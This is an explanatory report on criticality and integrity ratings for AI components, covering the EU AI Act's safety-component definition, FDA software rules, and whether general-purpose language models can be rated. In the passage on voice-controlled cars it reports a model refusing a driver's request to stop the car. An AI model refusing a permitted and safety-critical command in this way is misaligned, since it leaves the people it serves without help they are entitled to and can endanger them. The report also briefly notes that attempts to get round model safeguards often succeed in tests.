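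In several cases, evidence that the rating was too low arrived before the worst accident. The captain of Lion Air's earlier flight reported the airspeed and altitude problems but not the stall warning or the cut-off switches, and the manager on duty treated them as routine. Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Most were minor collisions in which another car rear-ended the test car, but in one, an operator had to take over to avoid a head-on crash.

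After a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave a patient an overdose in 1985, AECL, its manufacturer, could not reproduce the fault. It blamed a switch and claimed that its repair had made the machine safer by at least five orders of magnitude, but more overdoses followed. After an incident, engineers should therefore review the original rating as well as repair the part they suspect.

### What a list of accidents leaves out

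Accident investigations do not show how often low ratings are wrong, because they leave out the low-rated components that never hurt anyone. Suppose engineers give 100,000 components a low rating, 1,000 of those ratings are wrong, and ten of the wrong ratings lead to famous accidents. All ten accidents would involve a wrong rating, even though 99 per cent of the ratings were right. The ten accidents would look the same if 50,000 of the ratings were wrong.

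Accidents also don't show which components were rated too high. Too high a rating costs money and may keep a component off the market, but it doesn't cause accidents. The reviews of British fuel depots after the Buncefield explosion are more informative, because the regulator collected studies from depots whether or not they had had an accident. Among the studies that resulted in a SIL 2 rating, many more had a level that was too high by their own figures than too low. This was a small group of plants under close scrutiny after an explosion, so the balance may well differ elsewhere.

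Hindsight makes the mistakes look more obvious than they were. An investigator who knows that a sensor failed can easily see that MCAS needed two sensors. Boeing's engineers had to pick that hazard out of many others, most of which never caused an accident. The warnings also look clearer in hindsight, because components that never fail badly produce odd readings and minor incidents too.

A regulator could get a better estimate by picking low ratings at random and having a separate team redo them without seeing the originals. If the team confirmed 59 in a row, the regulator could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in twenty low ratings was wrong, assuming the team's own judgement was right. That assumption would be open to question, as the car-safety specialists' disagreement over the driverless pod shows.

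## Who decides that an AI system is a safety component

Whether a product falls under safety law at all often depends on what it is for, as in WHOOP's dispute with the FDA. Regulators usually start from the product's intended purpose, which is the use its provider states for it. The provider is normally the company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions for use, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. This definition appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act. Lawmakers need a starting point like this because one model can have many uses. An excavator's person detector, for example, can draw boxes on a monitor or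 stop the machine, and a regulator has to classify it before anyone has bought it. The weakness is that the company stating the purpose also has to pay for meeting the requirements of a demanding classification.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot rule out risky uses in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote them. If the sales material presents a system as suitable for almost anything, the Commission treats the risky uses as intended too. These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

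### The amended definition

The Act's heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. AI in a regulated product, such as a lift or a gas appliance, is high-risk if it is a safety component of the product or the product itself, and if EU law also requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. Under Article 3(14), a component qualifies in either of two ways:

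- **By purpose.** It fulfils a safety function, which now means that its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or to property.
- **By consequence.** Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

Recital 7, in the regulation's preamble, confirms that the provider determines the purpose. It also explains that the old wording was changed because it was unclear and risked classing too many systems as high-risk.

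Two new paragraphs in Article 6 deal with borderline products. Under Article 6(1a), a system is not a safety component if people use it solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Under Article 6(1b), however, such a system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

A provider's description can bring a system into the high-risk class but cannot by itself keep it out. The European Commission gives the example of a model that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The model is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, even though saving fuel is not a safety function. A model that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because its failure would just leave the house cold or increase the heating bill.

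For the test of consequence, the Commission's draft describes endangerment as an increase in hazard and requires more than a theoretical possibility of harm, but it sets no probability threshold. Article 6(1b) mentions health and safety but not property, which the definition includes. On a literal reading, an energy-saving model that could wear out a lift's motor without putting anyone at risk might therefore not count as a safety component.

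The duties for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than lawmakers first planned. But the 2026 regulation moved machinery into the group of products that already included cars and aircraft, for which the Act's requirements take effect through each industry's own law. The Commission must therefore write matching requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by the same date. The AI rules for the excavator's stop function will come from the Machinery Regulation.

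### A maintenance model for a lift

Suppose a model uses a lift's motor current, door timings and vibration to predict which parts will soon need replacing, and the provider sells it as a remote service. The Act can still apply, because the Commission's draft covers add-ons and remote services as well as built-in software. Lifts also meet the condition on outside assessment.

The model's purpose is service efficiency if the provider sells it as a way to reduce breakdowns and call-outs, but it is injury prevention if the provider advertises it as a way to find worn brakes before they slip. The Commission's list of safety functions includes detecting wear in parts whose failure could hurt someone.

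The consequence of failure depends on the maintenance contract. If a mechanic still inspects the brakes at fixed intervals, a missed warning leaves passengers about as safe as they were without the model. If the maintenance company sends a mechanic only when the model issues a warning, a worn brake that the model misses could stay in service for months.

| How the provider describes the model | Fixed inspections continue | The model decides when to inspect |
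|---|---|---|
| Reduces breakdowns | Not a safety component | Safety component, by consequence |
| Finds worn brakes | Safety component, by purpose | Safety component, by both tests |

The two tests give different results in the top right and bottom left of the table. At the top right, the provider describes the system as a convenience, but people could die if it fails, so Article 6(1b) overrides the description. At the bottom left, a provider that advertises a safety benefit takes on duties that a competitor with an identical model avoids by not advertising it. Some companies will probably remove the word "safety" from their brochures. This does little direct harm as long as the inspections continue, but building owners will know less about what the model can find.

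The provider may not control which column applies. A maintenance company can drop the fixed inspections years after buying the service. If this changes the model's intended purpose, Article 25 can transfer the provider's duties to that company. A careful provider would state in the instructions that the inspections must continue, and check periodically that they do.

The European Commission has published a gas pipeline example similar to the top-left cell of the table. In the example, a predictive-maintenance tool is not high-risk because the existing safety systems "remain independently operational". That reasoning would fail if the tool and the pipeline's shutdown system relied on the same pressure sensor.

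### An assistant that summarises alarms

When something goes wrong at a gas terminal, the operator may get hundreds of alarms within minutes. Suppose a language model condenses them into five lines. Its provider can call this user assistance, the first item on the list of exclusions. The provider could equally say that the same software helps operators notice dangerous conditions sooner, which is close to the Commission's example of monitoring for situations that may lead to harm.

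If the summary leaves out an alarm for rising pressure, the operator may do nothing. The danger is small if the full list stays on the next screen and an independent system shuts the plant down automatically, but much larger if the operator works from the summary alone. A provider that relies on the full list as a safeguard should also show that operators read it, because the radiologists in the mammography experiment could see the whole image and still followed wrong suggestions.

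The assistant would probably fall under a different part of the Act from the lift model, because a gas terminal is a site and not a regulated product. The Act also lists particular uses of AI as high-risk, including safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for these uses apply from 2 December 2027.

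McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft guidelines, explains that this applies only to operators that authorities have designated critical entities. The same assistant could therefore be high-risk at one terminal and not at another. Petrol supply is not on the list, so an assistant at a depot like Buncefield would fall outside this part of the Act, however dangerous its mistakes were.

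According to McCann FitzGerald, the Commission's draft excludes infrastructure tools that only support or inform people, but includes a system that monitors critical functions by looking for anomalies in an electricity grid's data. That distinction is hard to apply to the alarm assistant because, like the anomaly detector, it gives information to an operator who then has to act. The draft came out two months before Article 6(1b) became law, and a general exclusion for informational tools now looks hard to defend where operators depend on them.

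### American rules for medical advice

US law gives more weight to whether a professional can check the software's advice. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version only three weeks old, explains when such software is not a medical device. It must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace or continuous glucose readings.
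2. It works with medical information, such as diagnoses, laboratory results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

The version of the opioid model that only recommends a flow rate to a nurse cannot control the pump, but it still fails the first criterion and is a device if it reads the patient's pulse and breathing continuously. The developer could switch to readings that nurses take on their rounds, but the model would still fail the third criterion because a single exact flow rate is a specific instruction.

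Since January, the FDA has been more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation. It does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) links the change to the US administration's emphasis on deregulation. The leniency would not apply to the opioid model if the nurse had to act within minutes, because the FDA holds that people making urgent decisions lack the time to review the software's reasoning and are more likely to over-rely on it. A sepsis alarm would fail the fourth criterion for the same reason.

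How strictly the FDA regulates predictive software can depend on the period the prediction covers. The FDA would be lenient towards software that uses weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test to predict a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke. If the same software predicted the risk for the next 24 hours, it would be a device under full oversight.

The FDA's examples of software outside the device rules include tools that help professionals assemble discharge papers. The FDA might therefore never review the language model that wrote "take these with your usual painkillers", provided a clinician checked its drafts and could see what they were based on. If the model sent the instructions straight to patients, it would be a device, because the exclusion covers only software for professionals.

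None of the four criteria concerns how badly a patient could be hurt. A poor choice of cancer drug can kill a patient over several months, even though a doctor has plenty of time to review it. The fourth criterion concerns whether the software makes a review possible, but a busy doctor may not do one. The FDA suggests that some developers may need to test this with users. The EU's approach seems better here because Article 6(1b) makes the consequence of failure decisive, whatever the provider intended.

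In the US, severity matters once the software is a device and its manufacturer has to apply to the FDA. Under the agency's 2023 guidance on software submissions, the manufacturer provides either basic documentation or enhanced documentation, which adds the detailed software design and more of the test records. The enhanced level applies if a software failure could create a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury, before the manufacturer counts any safeguards.

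The infusion pump with the flow restrictor would therefore need enhanced documentation, although the restrictor could reduce its software to Class B or even Class A under IEC 62304. The FDA's documentation level determines what a reviewer sees, while the safety class determines how the manufacturer develops the software. A reviewer can reject the manufacturer's choice of documentation level, but a company that decides its software is not a device at all may have no application to review.

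### Do companies classify their own products too low?

A low classification saves a company money and gets its product to market sooner. Under the AI Act, the provider makes the first assessment and national authorities supervise it. For the listed high-risk uses, a provider that claims one of the Act's exemptions must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. No similar register covers a company that decides its lift model was never a safety component, so an authority would have to find out that the model existed before it could question the decision.

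*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake never engages. Ståhl and Romani warn that narrowing the definition further could remove AI-supported braking from the high-risk class. Under the present text, such braking should stay in that class because it is meant to prevent injury and its failure could cause one. Their complaint about machinery is more immediate, because forklift makers will have no binding AI-specific requirements until the Commission adds them to the Machinery Regulation.

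There is little direct evidence of how companies classify safety components under the Act, partly because the duties have not started. A comparable case is New York City's law on hiring software, which requires employers to publish a bias audit if they use certain automated tools but gives them considerable freedom to judge whether their tool counts. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. It could not determine how many of the others had broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that the law did not cover theirs.

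The British fuel depots that chose SIL 2 mostly erred in the other direction, but they had to send their studies to a regulator, whereas the New York employers did not have to leave any record. The two groups differ in too many ways to support a firm conclusion, but the comparison suggests self-classification works better when someone is likely to check it.

A broader definition also has drawbacks. Jama Software's *The AI Act’s Fine Line on Critical Infrastructure* reports that member states excluded AI cybersecurity tools from the definition during the negotiations because infrastructure operators would otherwise have lost almost every commercial anti-virus program. In the US, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee,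 argued that its extra conditions held back useful software.

Assessors also have limited time. If a group of them has 1,000 working days a year, it can spend five days on each of 200 systems but only half a day on each of 2,000. This objection is weaker in the EU, because AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if the product already needs outside assessment. But some manufacturers can avoid using an outside assessor by following approved standards. If their product contains high-risk AI, they can do this only if approved standards or specifications also cover the Act's AI requirements. Those standards are late, so a broad definition could still send more products to outside assessors.

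It is also hard to tell in advance which features are harmless. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, cited by Jama Software, points to India's 2012 blackout, perhaps the largest in history, which followed a miscalculation of peak demand. The Commission's draft treats forecasting electricity demand as optimisation, and so not high-risk, when other systems handle the core safety functions. That is reasonable if those systems can cope with a badly wrong forecast, which somebody has to check.

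Requiring companies to record why they think a component's failure would not endanger anyone would be an improvement and would take little work. For the lift model, a page naming the inspections that must continue would be enough. An authority could check it, and the maintenance company could see which inspections it could not safely drop.

### One class for very different dangers

High-risk status under the AI Act triggers duties including risk management, checks on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act does not divide high-risk systems into levels like SIL 1 to SIL 4. A model that times a lift's doors and a model that shuts down a pressure vessel before it bursts can both be high-risk, although a failure might cause a bruised arm in the first case and an explosion in the second. The provider has to work out how much testing each model needs.

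The amended Act adjusts one duty to the size of the company. A provider's quality management system must be proportionate to the size of its organisation, although a small provider must still reach the necessary level of protection. A SIL does not depend on the size of the manufacturer.

The petrol depot shows the difference between a legal class and an engineering level. Its automatic shut-off needed SIL 3 when the operator missed one potential overfill in ten. Suppose an alarm assistant now hides one high-level alarm in 20, and the operator responds to the rest as before. The operator's failure rate rises from 10 to 14.5 per cent. The shut-off still needs SIL 3, but it may now fail in at most one demand in 2,900 instead of one in 2,000. The assistant would have to hide about 45 per cent of the alarms before the shut-off needed SIL 4.

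A lawyer applying the Act's definition to a similar assistant at a gas terminal would have to decide whether an increase from 10 to 14.5 per cent endangers anyone. The engineer's calculation would help, but the Act sets no threshold to compare it with.

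## Whether a general-purpose model can be given a level

All the ratings described so far start from a function, such as stopping an excavator or setting the flow of a drug. Developers build general-purpose models, such as large language models, without a particular function in mind. A hospital might use one to draft discharge instructions, summarise alarms and answer staff questions, and the developer may not know about any of these uses. A sceptic can argue that such a model has no criticality level.

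### The argument against a level

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A criticality level belongs to a function.
2. Engineers must specify a function before they can list the ways it could fail.
3. A general-purpose model has no bounded specification.
4. Therefore the model itself has no level.

A safety integrity level (SIL) belongs to a whole safety function, but components can have ratings too. Under IEC 61508, a supplier can claim a systematic capability for a part, which reflects how carefully the supplier developed it, not how much harm its failure could do. A general-purpose model could in principle have this kind of rating without being assigned to a safety function.

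Premise 2 is too strong. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) supports part of it, noting that hazard analysis looks for deviations from what a system should do, and that this works for conventional systems because their scope is tight. But complete specifications are rare for any learned system. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes safety requirements as scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and expert knowledge. Engineers can analyse a person detector even though nobody can define a person in pixels, because they need only a list of the outputs that could hurt someone, not a full specification.

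Premise 3 is true of the model as its developer sells it. Khlaaf considers the risks of general models "intractable" to evaluate because they have so many applications, and notes that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than a generic vehicle. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) calls safe general-purpose AI "an oxymoron" and argues that no model can be safe in isolation. But the premise can be false of a model inside a product if the product limits what the model's output can do.

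The conclusion therefore holds for the model on its own, but not necessarily for the same model in a hospital or a car.

### Parts built before anyone knows their use

Carmakers already buy parts from suppliers who do not know which vehicle the part will go into. ISO 26262 calls such a part a safety element out of context. Microcontrollers and communication software are common examples. According to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, the supplier assumes a set of safety requirements, develops the part to the ASIL it has chosen for them, and writes a safety manual listing the conditions the buyer must meet. The carmaker checks the assumptions against the real vehicle. If they don't match, it must add safeguards or choose another part.

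This is hard even for simple parts. McDermid and colleagues give the example of an electric motor that one of them advised on. A car might have one motor per wheel, one on the rear axle, or some combination, and covering every arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual design.

A model developer could still assume one narrow requirement, such as choosing one of six driving commands based on a spoken request, and test the model against it. The difficulty is that the model can also do many other things. ISO 26262 accepts unneeded functions in a part if the buyer can ensure they stay inactive. For ordinary software, ZVEI suggests removing the unused code, monitoring which parts of the program run, or calling only the necessary interfaces. Engineers have no reliable way to find and remove the weights that let a model write poetry or give chemistry advice, so they can only restrict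 its inputs and outputs.

Medical device makers handle bought-in software differently. IEC 62304 calls it software of unknown provenance, or SOUP. In *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems*, Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues (2021) describe SOUP as widely available third-party software that was not developed for use in a medical device, and consider applying the idea to trained models. According to MedDeviceGuide, a guide for manufacturers, the device maker must name each SOUP item and its version, state what the device needs it to do, and review its known bugs.

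A hospital supplier could name a language model and write its requirements without the developer's help, but a list of known bugs would be harder to produce. A database company can publish a bug together with the conditions that trigger it. A model developer might report that the model answered 3 per cent of medical questions wrongly, but the supplier still would not know which questions to avoid. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* notes that many open-source language models would count as software of unknown provenance (SOUP), and concludes that device makers will need new documentation from the developers.

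Some standards also give credit for service history, a long record of use without dangerous failures. The software must have stayed the same, the conditions of use must have been similar, and users must have reported any failures. Popular language models answer a great many requests, but nobody checks most of the answers, and few of the answers resemble a discharge letter.

A hospital could build its own record of a model's performance. If staff check 500 letters a day and find no dangerous error in 60 days, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one letter in 10,000 contains one. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take more than 16 years at the same pace, and the developer would probably have withdrawn the model long before then. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) cites OpenAI's and Anthropic's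 public pages on the models they are retiring.

| Arrangement | What it needs | What a buyer of a closed model usually gets |
|---|---|---|
| Safety element out of context | Assumed safety requirements, an ASIL and a safety manual | Usage rules and evaluation results, but no ASIL |
| SOUP | A named version, requirements for this device, known bugs | A version name, general test scores, some described weaknesses |
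| Service history | An unchanged version, similar use, reported failures | Heavy use, few checked answers, and a retirement date |

Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, point out in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* that a carmaker has no say in a closed model's training and little access to its technical details. Previously, it could require a supplier to document every step from data collection to testing. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) also finds that limited transparency makes these models hard to audit, and calls for repeated certification as they change. A buyer that downloads an open-weight model can avoid such changes by keeping the same file for as long as it likes, but it still won't know exactly what the model learned from.

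### One model behind many functions

A fault in a pump's dosing software affects only pumps, but a general-purpose model may serve hundreds of unrelated functions. ALLAI, a Dutch policy group, warns in *Trustworthiness of GPAI* (2024), its submission to an EU consultation, that such models can become single points of failure for countless applications. If a developer changes a model without changing its name, every function that uses it gets the new behaviour at once, much as CrowdStrike's customers all received the same faulty file.

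Suppose a hospital uses one model for ten functions with low criticality ratings, and pharmacists catch the errors in each. When one function fails, the pharmacists get 20 extra queries a day and can cope. If an update makes all ten fail together, they get 200. Someone analysing any one function separately could correctly treat the pharmacists as a safeguard, but they may not be able to cope when all ten fail at once.

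The risks from low-rated uses also add up when nothing unusual happens. If the hospital tolerates one serious injury in 200 years from each use, 40 uses at that limit would together cause one every five years. Aviation regulators dealt with a similar problem by dividing the total allowed risk for an aircraft among its failure conditions. Hospitals have no comparable total for a language model, and some uses may never get a rating. *Introducing Adjunct Medical Products and Artificial Intelligence Governance Gaps* describes software that schedules patients, transcribes consultations or sends medication reminders. Much of it falls outside device law because its stated purpose is administrative, although it can pose considerable risks to patients. For cars, *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) reports that safety analyses have traditionally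 left out QM components, even though some of these can contribute to hazards in automated driving.

McDermid and colleagues warn that if engineers adapt one underlying model both to do a task and to check it, the model's limitations may affect both versions in the same way. A buyer may not notice that the two versions share a model, since two suppliers can sell differently named products built on it.

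A hospital could reduce these risks by keeping the model at a fixed version, trying each update on one function before the others, and listing which functions depend on which model. The list takes little work, and the hospital needs it to add up the risks across functions that share a model.

### How language models perform in safety-related tasks

Recent studies have given language models tasks in which a mistake could hurt someone. Most of the models are at least a generation behind the best available in December 2026, so the reported error rates are probably too high for current models. But some of the problems do not depend on the model.

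In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) asked four small open models whether to allow commands to industrial machines. One command was to run a machine at 100 revolutions a minute, which is safe if the light curtain (a protective beam) is clear and unsafe if somebody has interrupted it. They built 15 such pairs, in which the same command was right in one machine state and wrong in the other.

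A model that judges from the command alone cannot be right in both the safe and the unsafe state except by luck. If it allows the command with probability *q*, it is right in the safe state with probability *q* and in the unsafe state with probability 1 − *q*, so on average it gets exactly one of the two right. Two models solved none of the safe-unsafe pairs. One allowed everything and scored 34 per cent across the 50 test cases. The other refused everything and scored 66 per cent, only because more of the cases were unsafe.

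When the four models also had the rules and the state of the machine, they solved 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 pairs. A short conventional program solved all 15. The program's score proves little about safety, since the same rules had defined the right answers, but it suggests a sensible division of labour in which the language model works out what the operator wants and the program decides whether the machine may do it now.

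Feakins and colleagues tested an open-source system that turns a driver's speech into driving commands. They spoke 30 commands to each of four models. The models chose the same action as a simple keyword program in 57 to 70 per cent of cases. These percentages measure agreement with the keyword program, not accuracy. For example, the program and all four models responded to "Please speed up" by changing to the left lane.

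GPT-5.2 took an average of 3.1 seconds to act on a spoken command. A car at 100 km/h travels 86 metres in that time. Gemini 3 Flash once took 105 seconds, during which the car would travel nearly three kilometres. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, refused a request to stop the car, apparently because it treated this as a request it should not help with. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that thirty commands are too few to show how often such failures happen, but a hazard analysis of a voice-controlled car should now include a refusal to stop.

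*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on written transcripts of 1,000 radio messages from the ground frequencies at Singapore's Changi Airport. GPT-5.1 scored 0.77 out of 1 on an ordinary measure of how well it picked out details. But it identified the instruction and every safety-critical detail correctly in only 42 per cent of messages, the best result of any model tested. When GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, worked from the output of a speech-recognition program instead, its share of fully correct messages fell from 16 per cent to about zero.

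The other study looked at readbacks, in which a pilot repeats an instruction so that the controller can catch a misunderstanding. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 readbacks, 700 of them with an error, and asked models to rate how dangerous each one was. GPT-4o mini rated the danger too low in 46 per cent of cases and Qwen-Plus in 5 per cent. The two had been almost equally good at extracting the content of instructions, so a general score for understanding would not have shown this difference.

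Extra training on such examples took a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 38 to 91 per cent correct danger ratings. It still rated the danger too low in 8 per cent of the readbacks, which made up almost nine in ten of its remaining mistakes. Errors are far more common in this test set than in real pilots' readbacks, so the figures do not predict how often the model would miss one in use.

Error rates are easier to find than proposed ratings, but *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* does discuss a rating. It proposes a bedside system that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will need a ventilator or die. The case it gives for Canada's moderate-risk Class II is that physicians review every output, the system controls no equipment, and a wrong output is expected to delay treatment rather than deny it. The paper gives equal weight to the case for a higher class,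 which is that the predicted events are life-threatening and the system's written output may name a specific drug. Both cases concern how the system is used at the bedside, and neither requires a rating of the model itself.

### What regulators have decided

Regulators also start with the job a system is meant to do. According to *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*, a general tool such as ChatGPT is a medical device in the EU only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. It is not enough that the tool can answer medical questions or that people use it to do so. *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2025) explains that an application built on the model for a medical purpose does qualify as a device. The law therefore treats the model and the application separately, as the sceptic would want. It also leaves doctors free to ask an unrated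 general model the same questions that a rated application is built to answer.

Detailed rules for devices that use generative AI are still being prepared. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* lists a 2026 discussion paper issued for feedback on how to regulate them, and draft review points from Japan's device agency, the PMDA.

Aviation is further from accepting language models. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) finds conventional assurance workable for some learned functions up to DAL C, such as classifying runway signs, but those are narrow models with a defined task. EASA's June announcement added reinforcement learning and symbolic AI to its guidance and did not mention language models. Ryan lists a session on them at the agency's September conference, where they were still a research topic.

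### Levels based on capability

Developers of the most capable models assign another kind of level, based on what a model can do rather than what it is used for. McDermid and colleagues describe the versions in use around the start of 2025. Google DeepMind set critical capability levels in four areas: acquiring resources to run copies of itself, helping to create biological threats, automating cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches one of these levels needs stronger protection against theft and tighter controls on its use. OpenAI tested for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as for persuasion and autonomy. It removed persuasion from the list in April 2025, so a developer can drop a threshold without changing its models.

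The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice gives more detail and requires developers to assign four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines this requirement. The safety standards for machines and aircraft also cover who checks whose work, but they have four or five levels, while the Act has one threshold.

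Capability levels cover dangers that a function-based analysis would miss. If somebody uses a hospital's language model to plan a biological attack, no hospital function has failed, so the danger would not appear in the analysis of discharge letters. The hospital could also do little about it, because the attacker could use the same model elsewhere. Only the developer can test for this danger and limit it for everyone.

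They miss nearly everything that the earlier schemes were designed to catch. The opioid dosing model could be tiny, unable to write malware or design a pathogen, and still kill a patient. A model far above the EU's threshold might have no task more dangerous than planning the hospital's menus. McDermid and colleagues also note that attempts to get round a model's safeguards may succeed tens of per cent of the time in tests, whereas safety engineers often need fewer than one dangerous failure in a million operations. Whether such a success rate is alarming depends on what the model controls.

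The two kinds of level would be more useful together. McDermid and colleagues suggest using the weaknesses that developers find as prompts for hazard analysis. In the air traffic studies, for example, models often dropped conditions such as "after passing" a named point. A hospital could then ask what would happen if its model dropped "unless you have kidney disease" from a discharge letter. This would work only if developers described weaknesses in more detail than a single risk score provides.

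### Rating what the deployer lets the model do

The best answer to the sceptic is that someone other than the developer can supply the missing function. Khlaaf, who supports the third premise, recommends doing this through a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context.

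The maker of the voice-controlled car could let the language model send only six commands: stop, slow down, speed up, move left, move right and park. A conventional program would discard any other output and treat it as no command. Engineers could then ask what happens if each command comes at the wrong moment, comes too late or never comes. A team could answer these 18 questions in a day without knowing anything about the model's training. Moving left at the wrong moment might be the worst failure, and the carmaker would rate it for severity, exposure and controllability like any other. If a separate program checks that the lane is clear, the model may qualify for a lower level, provided the checking program is assigned the full level.

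This works because the carmaker limits the output. Written instructions to the model are a much weaker limit, since the model may not follow them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, warn that general-purpose systems can exceed the context-specific bounds that established methods rely on. Assessors cannot list every possible output of a hospital assistant that answers any question in free text. They would have to give it the level of the most dangerous use that staff could reasonably make of it, probably Class C under IEC 62304. Few suppliers would want to pay to meet the Class C requirements, so most would have an incentive to narrow the assistant's job.

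Setting a level is also easier than showing that a model meets it. The carmaker can decide that the model needs ASIL B but be unable to show that it qualifies, because the developer keeps the training records and the evidence comes almost entirely from tests. For now, this favours using closed general-purpose models for functions with low criticality levels, behind conventional safeguards.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* suggests that many safety-critical systems should use simpler models instead. This is a serious option when a job has only six possible outputs, although a simpler component can also misunderstand people. The keyword program also moved left when the driver asked to speed up, but an engineer could find the rule responsible and change it.

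## What happens to the level when the component's role grows

Engineers set a criticality level before a product enters service, based on what they expect it to do, where it will work and who will monitor it, all of which can change later. A carmaker that lets a language model send only six commands can rate those six, but the rating holds only until somebody adds a seventh. Boeing gave MCAS more authority without raising its rating even during development, when its own engineers controlled every change. Once a product is on sale, customers can make changes too.

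### Four ways for a rating to go out of date

Suppose the excavator's person detector starts out as a warning aid with no integrity level. Its maker might update the model by training it on new pictures. The machine might move from a quarry to a street with children and prams. The driver might rely on the detector more and stop checking the mirrors. Or the site owner might let the detector trigger the brakes by wiring its warning signal to them.

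Only an update changes the model. A new permission, a change of site or growing trust in the component leaves the weights file identical to the one the assessor saw, so repeating the original tests would not detect the change. An update appears in the developer's records, and a new permission appears in a wiring diagram or account settings, but a change of site or growing trust may leave no record.

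### What the change rules detect

Under IEC 61508, nobody may modify a safety system without an authorised request that lists the hazards the change could affect. Engineers then carry out an impact analysis to determine how far back in the development process they have to go. They might return to the data requirements if the excavator's maker retrains the detector, but they have to return to the hazard analysis and set a SIL if the site owner connects it to the brakes. A change in how people use the equipment is also a valid reason for a request, but somebody has to notice the change and file one.

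Aviation has a similar rule. Developers who modify software approved under DO-178C review the aircraft's safety assessment again, and if the software's level has risen, they must do the additional work the new level requires. Moving unchanged software to another type of aircraft triggers the same review. But an airline that starts flying its existing aircraft to snowier airports doesn't install anything, so its runway model could be used on many more snow-covered runways without anyone reviewing the model's level.

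*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a study from the University of the Witwatersrand, finds that practical guidance for the operating phase is still vague or leaves the process to developers and operators. It proposes monitoring for drift by comparing the model's inputs and outputs in service with those recorded during training. A drift monitor would probably detect the snow, but it would not detect that pilots had stopped looking out of the window, because that would not change the camera images.

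In the US, a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA application for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Applying each time would slow retraining, so in 2022 Congress let manufacturers seek approval for changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, first finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the changes, explain how they will be made and tested, and assess their benefits and risks. The maker of the opioid model could get approval to retrain it every year on new patient records, provided the model passed the same tests each time. But the changes must keep the device within its intended use, so the plan could not allow the model to go from advising to running the pump.

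Under the EU AI Act, a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act). The provider of a high-risk system may then need a new assessment.

Article 25 deals with changes made by others. A hospital, importer or any other company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the provider's duties, if it does one of three things:

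- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that stays high-risk;
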